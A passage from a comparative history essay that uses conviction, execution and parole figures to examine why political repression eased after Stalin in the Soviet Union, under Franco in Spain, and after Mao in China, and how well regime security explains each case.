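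Interior ministry officials had complained for years that the camps cost too much, and now the head of the KGB argued that closing them would cost more. Both claims may have been true, since camps were expensive to run and prisons were expensive to build. But if each side could use cost to support what it already wanted, cost alone probably did not decide the outcome.

Politics probably mattered more. The chapter presents S. N. Kruglov as the minister behind the plan, but Hardy's *The Gulag after Stalin* credits penal reform to Nikolai Dudorov, whom Khrushchev appointed to the post. This would make the plan part of Khrushchev's programme. Neither side won completely. Many camps survived under the name "colonies", and in 1970 the Soviet Union still had just over a million convicts. Most were ordinary criminals, so the size of the prison population is a poor measure of political repression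 after the 1950s.

### The arrests of 1957 and 1958

The Hungarian uprising in the autumn of 1956 strengthened the leaders who blamed Khrushchev's speech for unrest. An article in *Korni travy* (1996), a collection by young Russian historians, uses Soviet Supreme Court files to reconstruct what followed. Molotov gained a new ministry in November, and by January 1957 rumours were circulating in Moscow that he would replace Khrushchev.

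On 19 December 1956 the Presidium approved a secret letter to party organisations, which Serov and the prosecutor general, Roman Rudenko, had submitted. It called for firm action against "anti-Soviet, hostile elements" and drew particular attention to writers, artists, students and people who had returned from the camps. It also warned officials not to confuse enemies with Soviet citizens who had misjudged events through political immaturity. The leadership instead offered workers a concession that month, lowering the work quotas they had been complaining about.

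In January 1957 the Supreme Court drafted instructions telling judges, among other things, to avoid convicting honest people who had merely expressed unsound opinions. The KGB's chairman, Ivan Serov, tried to remove this restraint, sending back a version that told judges to avoid acquitting real enemies or sentencing them too lightly. The court never formally adopted its draft, but it had already sent copies to the lower courts. In every Soviet republic the KGB made more arrests in the first half of 1957 than in the previous six months, and in most republics the number rose between two and five times.

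Many of the victims had done little more than express an opinion. *The People of October 1956* (Makarov, 2016) lists 141 people who protested against the Soviet intervention in Hungary, half of them under 35. Anatoly Angel, an assistant engine driver from what is now Volgograd, was sentenced to five years for saying that the intervention was wrong. Sergei Babenko, a miner in his sixties, got eight years for putting an anonymous letter praising the workers of Hungary into a ballot box.

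Some Soviet lawyers found such cases embarrassing. In May 1957 N. A. Abramsky, a colonel in the military legal service, complained to the Central Committee about the prosecution of people who wrote hostile remarks on their ballot papers. He pointed out that the police had to violate the secrecy of the vote to identify them. He added that the remarks could hardly count as agitation, since nobody else could read them, and that the trial itself was the most damaging anti-Soviet agitation. In September the Academy of Sciences' law institute agreed that such prosecutions were politically undesirable.

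The number of convictions in 1957 is slightly uncertain. *Korni travy* gives 2,948 for all "counter-revolutionary" crimes, while Keruss (2016) gives 2,498 in a study of Latvian cases, *LPSR Valsts drošības komitejas vēršanās pret pretpadomju propagandu un aģitāciju*. The two figures have the same digits in a different order, so one is probably a misprint. Keruss adds that 84.5 per cent of the convictions, or about 2,110 of his total, were for anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda. For 1958 the KGB (1975) later reported 1,416 convictions for the same offence. In January 1959 Khrushchev nevertheless announced that the country had no political trials.

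### Khrushchev's victory over his rivals

In June 1957 Malenkov, Molotov and Kaganovich won a majority in the Presidium for removing Khrushchev. He appealed to the larger Central Committee, which backed him and expelled the three as an "anti-party group". Under Stalin, a defeat of this kind would probably have led to a show trial and execution. Khrushchev instead sent Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador, Malenkov to Kazakhstan to manage a power station, and Kaganovich to the Urals to run a factory. By Khrushchev's account, Kaganovich had telephoned him to beg that the party not treat them as it had treated people under Stalin.

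Within weeks of Khrushchev's victory over his rivals, the Supreme Court had a gentler draft of its instructions. The draft now described correcting past injustices as one of the most important tasks of Soviet courts, although it still demanded a merciless struggle against enemies. The *Korni travy* article cannot establish whether this draft ever took effect, and it finds no clear fall in convictions in the second half of 1957. It suggests that one reason was that Serov, the hardline head of the KGB, had supported Khrushchev against his rivals and so kept his influence. Khrushchev had just needed Serov's support to survive, so he was in a poor position to restrain him.

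Convictions fell substantially from 1958. In December of that year Khrushchev replaced Serov, and a new criminal law put an end to what the Marxist writer Tony Cliff called "administrative arrests and executions", which officials had ordered without a court. Many people who had gone to the camps in 1957 for loose talk came home on parole in 1959 or 1960, among them Angel and Babenko. The average number of convictions for anti-Soviet agitation continued to fall, as Yuri Andropov (1975), in *About Some Results of Preventive-Prophylactic Work of the State Security Organs*, reported to the Central Committee when he was head of the KGB:

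| Period | Convictions for anti-Soviet agitation | Average per year | People given preventive warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–62 | 1,601 | 400 | no central record |
| 1963–66 | 502 | 126 | no central record |
| 1967–70 | 381 | 95 | 58,298 |
| 1971–74 | 348 | 87 | 63,108 |

Khrushchev lost power in October 1964, so the second period is divided between him and his successors. Khrushchev's years compare badly with those of his successor Brezhnev, who has a more repressive reputation. Another KGB report from 1975 gives 3,448 convictions for 1958–66 and 1,583 for 1967–75, even though the later figure also covers a new offence of spreading slander about the Soviet system. The courts convicted almost as many people in 1958 alone as in the nine years from 1967 to 1975.

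### Repression by other means

The warnings in the table were usually talks with KGB officers or denunciations at workplace meetings, aimed at people who might commit a political offence. Andropov reported that for every person punished for anti-Soviet agitation between 1967 and 1974, the KGB had warned 96. Of the roughly 121,000 people who received warnings of all kinds in those years, only 150 later faced criminal punishment. The warnings were a form of preventive repression and partly explain the low number of convictions. Without central figures for the years before 1967, nobody can say how much of the fall in convictions under Khrushchev came from greater tolerance and how much from a switch to warnings.

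Khrushchev's claim that there were no political prisoners also gave officials a reason to disguise political cases. According to the website KGB Documents, they charged dissidents with theft or embezzlement, which kept the cases out of the political statistics and discredited the accused. Soviet psychiatrists also confined some healthy dissidents to mental hospitals. Khrushchev himself supplied a justification for this when he said, as quoted in Reddaway (1984), that people who still struggled against communism were clearly not in a normal mental state. Labour colonies continued to hold political prisoners, contrary to the claim in *"Arbeit Macht Frei" Soviet Style* that such prisoners from then on ended up in hospitals and not in prisons. In December 1975 the KGB counted 261 people in the colonies for anti-Soviet agitation alone.

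The government also still used open violence against large protests. In June 1962 workers in Novocherkassk, in southern Russia, went on strike over higher food prices and lower pay. Troops fired into the crowd and killed more than twenty people, and courts later sentenced seven protesters to death. Khrushchev had no serious rival at the time, but a strike that might spread to other cities threatened the regime as a whole.

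Khrushchev's treatment of the churches fits the instrumental view less well. Siegelbaum (2015) describes an anti-religious campaign that Khrushchev started in 1957 and that peaked in 1961, after he had defeated his rivals. Stalin had tolerated the Orthodox Church in his last decade, and no religious revolt had broken out since. Khrushchev seems to have pursued the campaign because he believed in communism and finally had the power to act on his beliefs.

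### Security against the other explanations

According to the Supreme Court's files, courts convicted 27,098 people of counter-revolutionary crimes in 1952 and 13,611 in 1953. The *Korni travy* article puts the 1957 figure at nearly four times that of 1956, so there were probably between 650 and 800 convictions in 1956. Political convictions had therefore fallen by about 97 per cent in four years, before Khrushchev defeated his rivals. The fall after 1958 was far smaller in absolute terms. Khrushchev's secure hold on power may help explain that later fall, but not the earlier one.

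The security of the regime as a whole is a better candidate for explaining the relaxation. By the early 1950s the Soviet Union had won the war, tested an atomic bomb and largely crushed the armed resistance in Ukraine and the Baltic republics, but it went on convicting tens of thousands of people a year until Stalin died. A supporter of the instrumental view could plausibly argue that the regime was already safe enough to relax and that only Stalin prevented it. That supporter would still have to accept that repression continued under a secure regime with a secure ruler.

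The crackdown after the Hungarian uprising is the best evidence for the instrumental view in the Soviet case. The leadership saw a threat, arrests rose across the country within months, and they fell again once the danger had passed. But even in 1957 the courts convicted only about a tenth as many people as in 1952, when the regime faced no comparable threat. Changes in the threat can explain why repression rose and fell after Stalin, but not why it stayed so far below its 1952 level.

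The leadership contest partly explains why repression eased. Beria and Khrushchev both had something to gain from breaking with Stalin's methods, which explains why the relaxation began when none of the leaders was safe. The contest explains less well why the relaxation lasted, since Khrushchev did not return to mass arrests after 1957, when he had much less need to discredit his rivals.

The leaders' wish to protect themselves explains more. Stalin had used the secret police against his own colleagues, and after Beria's arrest the leaders were determined to keep it under the party's control. *Korni travy* argues that the sudden rise in convictions in 1957 alarmed the leadership because it had never meant to let the KGB decide how many people to treat as enemies. Limits on the police that the leaders needed for their own safety, such as the end of sentencing without a court, also protected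 ordinary people, which would explain how a bargain among a few dozen politicians could reduce repression for millions.

The bargain is harder to explain with Egorov and Sonin's model, in which a leader who has killed cannot expect mercy. Most of the men who made the bargain had approved executions under Stalin, and they began by killing Beria. They may have been able to stop killing because they had acted against him together, so his death did not make any one of them seem more dangerous to the rest. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, they gave him a pension and a house outside Moscow. Convictions for anti-Soviet agitation kept falling under his successors, though trials of dissident writers soon resumed.

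## Spain under Franco, 1939–1975

General Francisco Franco became head of the rebel state in October 1936, three months after part of the army rose against Spain's elected Republican government. He won the civil war in the spring of 1939 and ruled until he died on 20 November 1975. His courts had tens of thousands of people executed after the victory, but by the mid-1960s his prisons held fewer than a thousand convicted political prisoners. Franco ruled throughout, so the change cannot have come from a successor who wanted to disown him, as Khrushchev disowned Stalin.

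### The executions after the civil war

Franco's courts treated the defenders of the legal government as the rebels. His side had declared martial law over the whole of Spain in July 1936, and army courts convicted people of "military rebellion" for having resisted it. Almost anyone who had lived in Republican territory could be found guilty. Franco's brother-in-law Ramón Serrano Suñer, interior minister at the end of the war, admitted in 1977 that the charge was absurd.

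Estimates of the number of executions after Franco's victory differ by a factor of more than two. Ruiz's *A Spanish genocide?* (2005) reports a count of 22,716 by a Francoist general and a figure of about 50,000 based on local studies of cemeteries and death registers. Preston's *El holocausto español* puts the number at around 20,000. By 1999, detailed local studies covered just under half of Spain's provinces, so the higher figure involved some extrapolation. Reports from the time that put the number in the hundreds of thousands were almost certainly wrong. In January 1945, for example, British diplomats reported 4,586 executions in the province of Guipúzcoa since 1936, but later research suggests about 600.

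The killing had been worse during the war, with about 100,000 executions in Franco's territory. It was worst at the beginning, when the rebels' hold was weakest. In the city of Seville, they executed 3,028 people between July 1936 and February 1937, but only 137 in the next eight months. Ruiz links this fall to the growth of a central state, which replaced arbitrary murder with military trials and could put prisoners in camps instead of shooting them. This fits the instrumental view fairly well.

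The executions after April 1939 fit this view less well, because the Republic had surrendered unconditionally and its army no longer existed. A supporter could call them preventive repression. The preamble to a 1943 law on military rebellion offers some evidence for this. As quoted by Molinero (2013) in *El Tribunal de Orden Público i la repressió política*, it declared that nobody should in future dare to depart from "a rigid social discipline". Molinero thinks the early repression was meant both to paralyse society and to take revenge.

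Court records from Madrid point more towards revenge. Ruiz examined over 3,100 death sentences from the province and found that alleged involvement in wartime murders of Franco's sympathisers was a major factor. In July 1939 a court tried the entire Republican leadership of the village of Valdepielagos. It sentenced only two men to death, holding them responsible for the murder of the local leader of the Falange, Spain's fascist party. The authorities later commuted both sentences. The Communist mayor went to prison for confiscating property. If the court had mainly wanted to remove future opponents, the mayor would have been an obvious target.

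Even Franco's ally Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, apparently thought the punishment excessive. When he visited Spain in October 1940, he is said to have advised Franco to win over the workers instead.

### Emptying the prisons

The regime later admitted that it held 280,000 prisoners in November 1940, and the true number was probably higher. Spain had about 20,000 prison places in 1939. In October 1940 Máximo Cuervo, the director of prisons, gave Franco a breakdown that adds up to about 234,000 prisoners: 106,130 with military convictions, 33,896 whose sentences still needed confirmation, and 94,286 awaiting trial. Of those with military convictions, 8,340 were under sentence of death.

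By then the government had already begun to reduce the numbers. An order of 25 January 1940 set the sentences military courts should give for 82 kinds of "rebellion". Thirteen of the seventeen offences with an automatic death penalty involved murder. New commissions in each province reviewed earlier sentences and could recommend reducing but not increasing them. After 1941, more than half of the death sentences in Madrid were commuted.

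The commissions worked slowly, and one of the people who complained that they were too harsh was the air minister, General Juan Yagüe, whose troops had massacred Republican prisoners at Badajoz in 1936. From April 1941 the government granted parole to people serving up to twelve years. It raised the limit to twenty years in March 1943 and to thirty in December 1943, except for people convicted of murder. Ruiz found these figures in the Justice Ministry's files:

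| Year | Civil war prisoners released on parole |
|---|---|
| 1941 | 47,234 |
| 1942 | 29,353 |
| 1943 | 57,549 |
| 1944 | 24,721 |
| 1945 | 9,860 |

In October 1945 Franco pardoned everyone convicted of civil war offences, again except those held responsible for murders. This was an amnesty in the sense used here, although in Spanish law an amnesty also wipes out the offence. Franco issued about fifteen pardons during his rule, often to mark religious or patriotic anniversaries, but never an amnesty in the Spanish legal sense.

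### Safety at home or fear of the Allies

Fear of an Allied victory cannot have started this leniency. Many historians do attribute it to the Second World War, and date the change to the Allied landings in North Africa in late 1942, the fall of Mussolini in 1943 or the Allied victory in 1945. Franco had leaned towards Germany and Italy, so he had reason to worry about what the victors would do. But the order on sentencing came before Germany attacked France, and the first large paroles came when Germany dominated Europe. Ruiz also shows that 72.5 per cent of the post-war executions in Madrid and 84.5 per cent in Barcelona took place in 1939 and 1940.

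The course of the Second World War may have sped up the release of prisoners. Paroles fell in 1942 and almost doubled in 1943, as the war turned against Germany and Italy. The pardon of October 1945 also looks like a gesture to the victorious Allies, but it left far fewer prisoners to free than its sweeping terms suggest, because about 169,000 had gone home on parole in the five years to the end of 1945, four-fifths of them before 1944.

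Ruiz attributes the releases to prisons and courts that could not cope with the number of cases the regime had created. In the threshold rule, this is a high cost of repression. That cost does not fully explain the releases, since a government that feared an uprising would hardly have freed so many former enemies. Total victory had made it safe to do so. Most of those released probably could not have taken power from Franco. Over two-thirds of those executed in Madrid, Alicante and Albacete were workers or peasants, and many Republican leaders were dead or abroad.

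The regime released most of its civil war prisoners but kept arresting people who still resisted it. From the mid-1940s it fought a Communist-led guerrilla movement, and in April 1947 it issued a harsh decree against "banditry and terrorism". Mateos, in *Represión, información y propaganda*, estimates that the campaign killed or imprisoned more than 25,000 guerrillas and helpers. Police bulletins also record over 8,000 arrests of opponents between 1946 and 1951, which he considers an undercount. By February 1952 only 829 people were still serving sentences for the civil war, but the prison service had counted 5,796 political prisoners in 1951.

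### The American bases and the economic plan

In September 1953 the United States obtained air and naval bases in Spain in exchange for military and economic aid. This was probably the clearest improvement in the regime's security after 1939, because the strongest Western power now had an interest in its survival. The guerrilla war had also ended by about 1952. If security by itself reduced repression, the number of political prisoners should have fallen soon afterwards.

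The prison service counted 6,394 political prisoners in 1956, about 600 more than in 1951, though only 1,661 were serving a sentence. In February 1954, five months after Spain signed its agreement with the United States, eleven socialists received prison sentences of 12 to 30 years. During student unrest in 1956, the regime declared its first state of exception, which suspended legal protections such as limits on detention.

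Repression became milder towards the end of the decade. According to Mateos, a special military court for "extremist activities" then typically sentenced opponents to eight years, of which they usually served three. Military courts convicted 723 people in 1957 and 529 in 1959. Perhaps the alliance took several years to affect the courts, which would fit the finding that repression is slow to change. But with such a delay, other causes could also explain the change.

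In July 1959 the government adopted a stabilisation plan that devalued the peseta, cut public spending and opened the country to foreign trade and investment. Spain needed foreign loans at first, and then tourists and access to European markets. Bayona Fernandez argues in *Orden y conflicto en el franquismo de los años sesenta* that economic growth kept the better-off loyal to the regime but also produced more social conflict and opposition.

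The plan gave Spaniards no new political rights. A Public Order Law passed the same month was supposed to reduce the army's part in political repression, but it still treated collective work stoppages and unauthorised demonstrations as threats to public order. A decree of September 1960 again allowed military courts to try strikes with a political purpose as rebellion.

### Grimau and the Public Order Court

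The regime soon faced pressure at home and abroad. In 1962 it applied to join the European Economic Community. A wave of strikes broke out the same year, and the police arrested 2,438 people that year, 996 of them strikers. In June, Spanish opposition figures at a European congress in Munich called for democracy to be a condition of Spain's membership, and the government punished some of them when they came home. The International Commission of Jurists published a critical report on the rule of law in Spain.

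In November 1962 the police arrested Julián Grimau, a Communist organiser who had secretly returned from exile. A military court tried him for crimes he had allegedly committed as a policeman during the civil war, about 25 years earlier, and the prosecutor had no law degree. Despite an international campaign to save him, a firing squad shot him on 20 April 1963. The state garrotted two anarchists that August, then executed no political opponents for more than ten years.

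In December 1963 the government created the Public Order Court (TOP). It had three civilian judges, sat in Madrid and covered the whole country. It took over most political cases from the army, and defendants could choose their own lawyers. Nuñez de Prado Clavell and Ramirez Ruiz (2013), in *La oposición al franquismo en las sentencias del TOP*, see the court as a response to foreign criticism, intended to make Spanish justice look less military and to give lighter sentences. Molinero argues that the court reorganised repression but did not reduce it, since people were still tried for joining a party, handing out leaflets, meeting or marching. Military courts also convicted 1,821 civilians between 1963 and 1968, about 300 a year.

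Sentences became lighter. Piqueras (2022), reviewing the standard book on the court by the judge Juan José del Águila, gives totals of 3,884 judgments, 9,146 defendants and 11,958 years of prison, an average of about 1.3 years per defendant, including those acquitted. Mateos counts 1,236 convicted political prisoners in 1962 and 757 after a pardon in 1963, and the number stayed below a thousand until 1974.

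Eiroa San Francisco and del Águila Torres (2025) argue in *Cambios en las reivindicaciones, continuidades en los castigos* that repression remained intense after the 1950s, through new laws and institutions, rather than becoming more limited. They are right that the prison figures leave out many punishments. Mateos lists fines, expulsion from university, dismissal from work, blacklists and the removal of elected union representatives. Still, protest grew during the 1960s while the number of convicted prisoners fell. Fear does not explain the fall, because strikers and students were acting more and more openly. On average, they were probably less likely to go to prison than opponents ten years earlier.

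### The Press Law and the end of civil war prosecutions

Under a wartime law of 1938, censors had to approve newspapers before publication. Information minister Manuel Fraga's Press Law of March 1966 ended this requirement except in emergencies. Newspapers began to report more fully on strikes, student protests, and even disagreements within the government.

Criticizing Franco or the regime's basic principles remained dangerous. Publishers had to deliver copies to the authorities before distribution, so officials could seize an issue before anyone bought it. The ministry could also fine or suspend a newspaper, and from 1967 breaking the limits on expression was a crime. The government suspended the evening paper *Madrid* for four months in 1968 and closed it in 1971. Editors now had to guess what would get them punished, and many censored themselves.

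A decree of 31 March 1969 ended prosecutions for offences committed before 1 April 1939. A few men who had hidden in their homes for thirty years could now come out. The legal change was modest because the ordinary penal code already barred prosecution after twenty years, even for the gravest crimes. The decree overturned no convictions, and its preamble still called the civil war the "War of Liberation".

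### Harsher repression from 1968

The Basque separatist organisation ETA carried out its first planned assassination in August 1968, killing a police chief, Melitón Manzanas. The government responded that month with a decree that again allowed military courts to treat strikes and illegal meetings as rebellion. In January 1969, after a student named Enrique Ruano died in police custody and protests spread through the universities, the government declared a state of exception throughout Spain. The police arrested 735 people, slightly fewer than half of them students. Piqueras counts eleven states of exception between 1956 and 1975, seven of them after the start of 1967.

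In December 1970 a military court in Burgos tried sixteen people accused of belonging to ETA, some of them for the Manzanas killing. Strikes and demonstrations followed in the Basque Country, and foreign governments and the Vatican appealed for mercy. The government declared another state of exception, during which the police arrested 1,221 people. The court sentenced six defendants to death, but Franco commuted the sentences two days later.

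The Public Order Court also became busier. Molinero, using del Águila's figures, reports 22,660 proceedings involving about 50,600 people between 1964 and 1976, with continuous growth from 1968. Ruiz gives only 2,291 cases for 1974 and 1975 together, or about 1,150 a year, below the court's average of about 1,740. The two counts probably measure different stages of a case.

Mateos's figures on people formally charged also point to an increase. Of the 8,943 people charged, fewer than 5,000 were charged between 1964 and 1971. On average, that is at most 625 a year in those eight years and at least 788 a year from 1972 to 1976. Part of the rise has little to do with politics, because the court began to handle illegal possession of weapons in 1972. Of the 348 judgments that Nuñez de Prado Clavell and Ramirez Ruiz sampled, 16 per cent involved no political motive, and some cases involved gangsters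 or people stealing copper wire. The figures also include 1976, the year after Franco's death.

Molinero holds that military courts strengthened their role after 1968, but her figures do not show an increase in cases. The courts tried 1,817 civilians between 1969 and 1975, about 260 a year, slightly fewer than they had convicted each year before. The punishment in the most serious cases did change. A law of November 1971 gave the army jurisdiction over terrorism by organised groups.

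On 20 December 1973 ETA killed the prime minister, Admiral Luis Carrero Blanco, with a bomb under his car. That day the Public Order Court was due to begin trying ten leaders of the Workers' Commissions, an illegal trade union movement, in a case known as Process 1001. *The Juridical Press in the Last Days of Franco's Regime* describes how the assassination drew attention away from the case. The court sentenced the defendants, who had killed nobody, to between 12 and 20 years. A few years earlier, most socialists tried by the same court had received less than two years. The Supreme Court greatly reduced the Process 1001 sentences in 1975.

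On 2 March 1974 the state garrotted Salvador Puig Antich, a young anarchist convicted of killing a policeman. It also executed Georg Welzel, an East German without a political cause who had killed a civil guard. In August 1975 a decree extended the use of summary trials and the death penalty for terrorism. On 27 September, less than two months before Franco died, firing squads shot two members of ETA and three of FRAP, a small Marxist group that had also killed policemen. Pope Paul VI had asked for clemency, and many European governments recalled their ambassadors in protest.

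### How closely repression followed the threat

Repression increased when opposition became more dangerous. The regime hunted the guerrillas in the 1940s, made mass arrests during the strikes of 1962 and resumed executions after ETA killed its prime minister. Molinero finds that the court's activity rose and fell with social conflict, after some delay.

The evidence that repression fell when the threat fell is weaker. The paroles of the 1940s followed a complete victory, as the instrumental view predicts, but the executions after that same victory are hard to explain as a response to danger. In the 1950s, the end of the guerrilla war and the American alliance made the regime safer, but prison numbers did not reflect this until several years later. In the 1960s, the number of convicted prisoners fell while opposition was growing.

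Economic need better explains the relaxation of the 1960s. A government that wanted tourists, investment and a trade agreement with democratic Europe had more to lose from military trials than in 1945. But this explanation does not cover the early 1940s, when Spain was poor and isolated, and it does not easily explain why the government tightened its laws in 1968, when the economy was still growing fast. In Wintrobe's model, a "tinpot" dictator would have kept relaxing repression as incomes rose.

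Foreign opinion seems to have affected the form of repression more than its amount. It helped move political trials to civilian judges and may have saved the six men condemned to death at Burgos. It did not save Grimau or the five men shot in 1975, because Franco accepted damage to Spain's standing abroad when he thought a case important enough.

When the regime carried out its last executions in 1975, Franco's own position was more secure than the dictatorship's future. He was 82 and gravely ill, and hardly anyone expected him to be deposed before he died. He had named Prince Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969, but he had relied on Carrero Blanco to keep the system intact, and parts of the government and the Church were already preparing for something different. If the executions served a purpose beyond punishment, it was probably to help the regime survive Franco's death.

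## China after Mao, 1976–1989

Mao Zedong died on 9 September 1976, after leading the Chinese Communist Party for more than thirty years. Over the next decade his successors cleared the names of huge numbers of people, stopped classifying villagers by what their families had owned before the revolution, and let peasants farm as households again. The three changes had different causes, and only the first two were mainly about repression. Collective farming controlled people's work more than their politics, although peasants who got their grain from a collective had good reason not to offend its leaders.

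Amnesty International's *Political Imprisonment in the People's Republic of China* (1978) describes the system Mao left behind. The law defined political crimes loosely, and each mass campaign added new types of offender. Officials could send people to forced labour without a court hearing. People classed as "class enemies" because of their family background or past politics had no political rights. The Cultural Revolution, which Mao launched in 1966 against supposed enemies of socialism inside and outside the party, probably killed more than a million people.

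### The arrest of the Gang of Four

Mao's wife, Jiang Qing, and three of her allies, later known as the Gang of Four, had gained more from the Cultural Revolution than any other politicians. On 6 October 1976 Mao's successor, Hua Guofeng, had them arrested with the help of the defence minister and the head of the leaders' bodyguard. Their supporters in Shanghai considered an armed uprising but gave up the idea.

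The arrests removed the people most likely to defend the persecutions, but Hua was slow to help the victims. He owed his position to Mao, and in February 1977 the official press announced that the party would uphold whatever Mao had decided and follow whatever he had instructed. This principle, the "Two Whatevers", made it hard to reverse any verdict Mao had approved. According to the 8964 Museum, an online museum about the protests of 1989, just over 4,600 officials convicted during the Cultural Revolution returned to their posts between October 1976 and December 1978.

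The work went faster after Hu Yaobang became head of the party's Organisation Department, which managed officials' careers, in December 1977. Hu had lost his own posts in the Cultural Revolution. The memoir *Hu Yaobang and the Xidan Democracy Wall* (2011) portrays him as perhaps the most democratically minded top leader in the party's history. This is a friend's judgement, but Hu's record in the job partly supports it.

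### The plenum of December 1978

Late in 1978 the party's leaders met for 36 days to prepare for a plenum, a full meeting of the Central Committee. According to the 8964 Museum, they reversed several of the most sensitive verdicts there. They cleared Peng Dehuai, who had died in 1974. Mao had dismissed him as defence minister in 1959 for criticising the Great Leap Forward. They also approved of the crowds who had gathered in Tiananmen Square in April 1976 to mourn the premier, Zhou Enlai, and to denounce the Gang of Four.

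The plenum confirmed these decisions between 18 and 22 December. It also abolished the "special-case groups" that had investigated officials without supervision, and affirmed party members' right to criticise even the top leaders within the party. The economist Angang Hu notes that the plenum dropped the principle of "taking class struggle as the key link" and made economic development the party's main task.

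In the communiqué, republished by Beijing Review (2009), the Central Committee argued that the party had to clear people who had been framed in order to consolidate its unity with the people and uphold its own prestige and Mao's. The committee praised Mao as a great Marxist and saw no hurry to judge the Cultural Revolution as a whole. Unlike Khrushchev, who denounced Stalin in 1956, China's leaders tried to free their predecessor's victims without attacking him.

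### Rightists

The "rightists" were people the party had punished after 1957, when Mao invited criticism of the party and then turned on the critics. Many lost their jobs or went to labour camps. The party began restoring their rights in the spring of 1978 and corrected nearly all the labels over the next two years or so.

The official number of rightists is about 550,000. Survivors and their families dispute this in a petition printed in China Rights Forum (2007), pointing out that the figure leaves out "moderate rightists" and people whom officials labelled counter-revolutionaries or traitors in the same period. Some people came home from the camps to have their cases reviewed and found that nobody had ever formally labelled them, although they had lived as rightists for 22 years.

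The party left about a hundred of the labels in place, which let it maintain that the campaign had been right in principle but had gone too far. Deng Xiaoping, the most powerful leader after 1978, had helped run the campaign as the party's general secretary, so a complete reversal would have been awkward for him.

The number of rehabilitations is uncertain. The People's Daily, the party's newspaper, claimed that the authorities had redressed more than three million cases, according to Wikipedia's *Rehabilitation of wrongful convictions*. The party had an interest in reporting a high figure, and one case could involve several people.

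### How officials reviewed a case

In *Villagers, Cadres, and the Politics of Rehabilitation in Post-Mao China, 1979–1982*, Long Yang uses personal files from a county in Hebei province to show how rehabilitation worked at the village level. The files concern village officials who had lost their party membership in the Socialist Education Movement, a mid-1960s campaign against corruption, superstition and sexual misconduct. More than 2 million of China's 11 million rural officials had cases brought against them in that campaign.

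A review of a punishment began when the punished official appealed or the county party committee ordered one. The county disciplinary commission then sent a team to the village. The team held meetings, interviewed the official's colleagues and neighbours, and asked them to write new statements. It discussed its findings with the official, who had to respond in writing, and sent a report to the county party committee for approval. If more than two witnesses withdrew their original testimony, the commission revised the punishment. If it could not verify the old evidence, it usually noted this and reduced the punishment.

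One man had lost his membership in 1965 for supposedly taking more than 100 yuan from the village's funds. The commission found that the main evidence against him was that he had bought a bicycle worth nearly 150 yuan. It restored his membership in 1979, and he set off firecrackers in his yard.

The party did not want to reopen every old case. Hu Yaobang told officials that only a limited number of verdicts from before the Cultural Revolution were wrong. This position let the leadership blame most of the injustice on the Gang of Four and on Lin Biao, Mao's former deputy. Local officials went further. The county in the files reopened all 680 of its expulsions, including those of people who had not asked for a review. Across Hebei, officials re-examined 41,000 such cases between 1978 and 1982 and fully cleared the accused in 31,000. Nationally, disciplinary bodies had revised more than 630,000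 punishments from the campaign by 1983, less than a third of the cases it had produced.

None of the officials in the county's files received compensation, and the commission did not pursue their accusers. The Organisation Department argued that nearly every party member had wrongly condemned colleagues at some time, so punishing people for it would only deepen old grudges. Stalin's successors made a similar bargain within the elite.

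Through the reviews, the party also rebuilt the disciplinary commissions it had lost in the Cultural Revolution. In 1979 alone, 2,521 of China's 2,579 counties re-established theirs. Yang therefore sees rehabilitation as part of an effort to consolidate the party's hold on power.

### The end of class labels

During the land reform around 1950, the party classified every rural family. Those labelled "landlords" or "rich peasants" lost their surplus land and remained under supervision for almost three decades. Beijing Review (1980) reported from villages near Beijing that about ten poorer households had been responsible for watching each labelled person. Labelled people could not vote, had to do collective labour, and attended a monthly meeting at which officials praised or criticised their behaviour.

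The CCP Central Committee's *Resolution of the CCP CC concerning the removal of class-status labels* is dated 11 January 1979, less than three weeks after the plenum. According to the magazine, more than 4 million people were still classified as landlords or rich peasants at the end of 1978, compared with about 50,000 a year later.

In the village of Tiangezhuang, nine people still had labels: three landlords, three rich peasants, two "counter-revolutionaries" and one "bad element". The party branch studied their files, asked villagers for opinions, and provisionally rated the conduct of three as good, four as ordinary and two as unsatisfactory. Each of the nine then gave an account of his behaviour to a meeting of his production team. Villagers pointed out that the two rated unsatisfactory had missed work because they were old and frail. The team voted to remove their labels too, and the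 county approved.

The party treated these people as enemies who had reformed. Nobody said that the labels had been wrong, so this was not quite rehabilitation. Local officials also seem to have judged reform differently from one another. Beijing municipality kept the label on about 700 of its 8,500 surviving landlords and rich peasants, or 8 per cent, compared with little more than 1 per cent nationally.

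The removal of class labels mattered most to the children, who had grown up with their parents' label. Wang Guangfu, a landlord's son born shortly before the land reform, was still single at 32 because no one would marry him. He married soon after his father lost the label, and his production team elected him deputy leader. His case was reported in a government magazine, and the government had an interest in publicizing grateful villagers, but the magazine also acknowledged that officials had persecuted such children for years.

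Because the relaxation in China extended to these 4 million people, it was more than a favour that politicians did for one another. But security does not explain its timing well. The old landlords had no land, weapons or organisation, and they had not threatened the party for at least twenty years before it stopped watching them. By 1979, however, the party believed less in class struggle, or at least its leaders were less willing to organise the country around it.

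### Household contracting

Under Mao, peasants belonged to production teams, typically of 20 to 30 households, which owned the land and planned the work. Members earned work points for each day's labour, and after the harvest the team divided what remained according to those points. In a team of 25 similar households, a family whose extra effort produced another 100 kilograms of grain might receive only about 4 kilograms of it.

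Household contracting replaced this system in stages:

1. The team contracted a job or a field to a small group of families and gave them extra work points if they did well.
2. The team contracted a plot to a single household, which delivered an agreed amount of grain in return for work points and kept all or part of anything above it.
3. The household gave up work points altogether. It paid the state's tax, sold the state a fixed quota, paid the team a contribution to shared costs, and kept the rest.

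At the third stage, the family kept all 100 extra kilograms. The collective still owned the land, and families held it under contracts that at first lasted only a few years.

The 1978 plenum sent the provinces draft rules on agriculture that prohibited contracting output to households. In 1980 the leadership allowed the practice in poor and remote areas, and in January 1982 it accepted all the main forms of contracting as socialist. The share of production teams using household contracting rose from about 1 per cent at the end of 1979 to 14 per cent at the end of 1980, 45 per cent at the end of 1981, 80 per cent in 1982 and 98 per cent in 1983.

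*The Household Responsibility System in China's Rural Reform* (Lin 1989) reports that Chinese agriculture grew by an average of 9.4 per cent a year between 1980 and 1985, faster than anywhere else in the world. *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (Lin 1992) used data from provinces that had adopted household contracting at different speeds, and attributed about half of the growth in output between 1978 and 1984 to the end of collective farming. Higher state prices also helped, mostly because farmers responded by using more inputs such as fertiliser. Other market reforms had very little effect. Some economists consider estimates like this too high, because better seeds and other results of agricultural research were also raising yields.

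### Who ended collective farming

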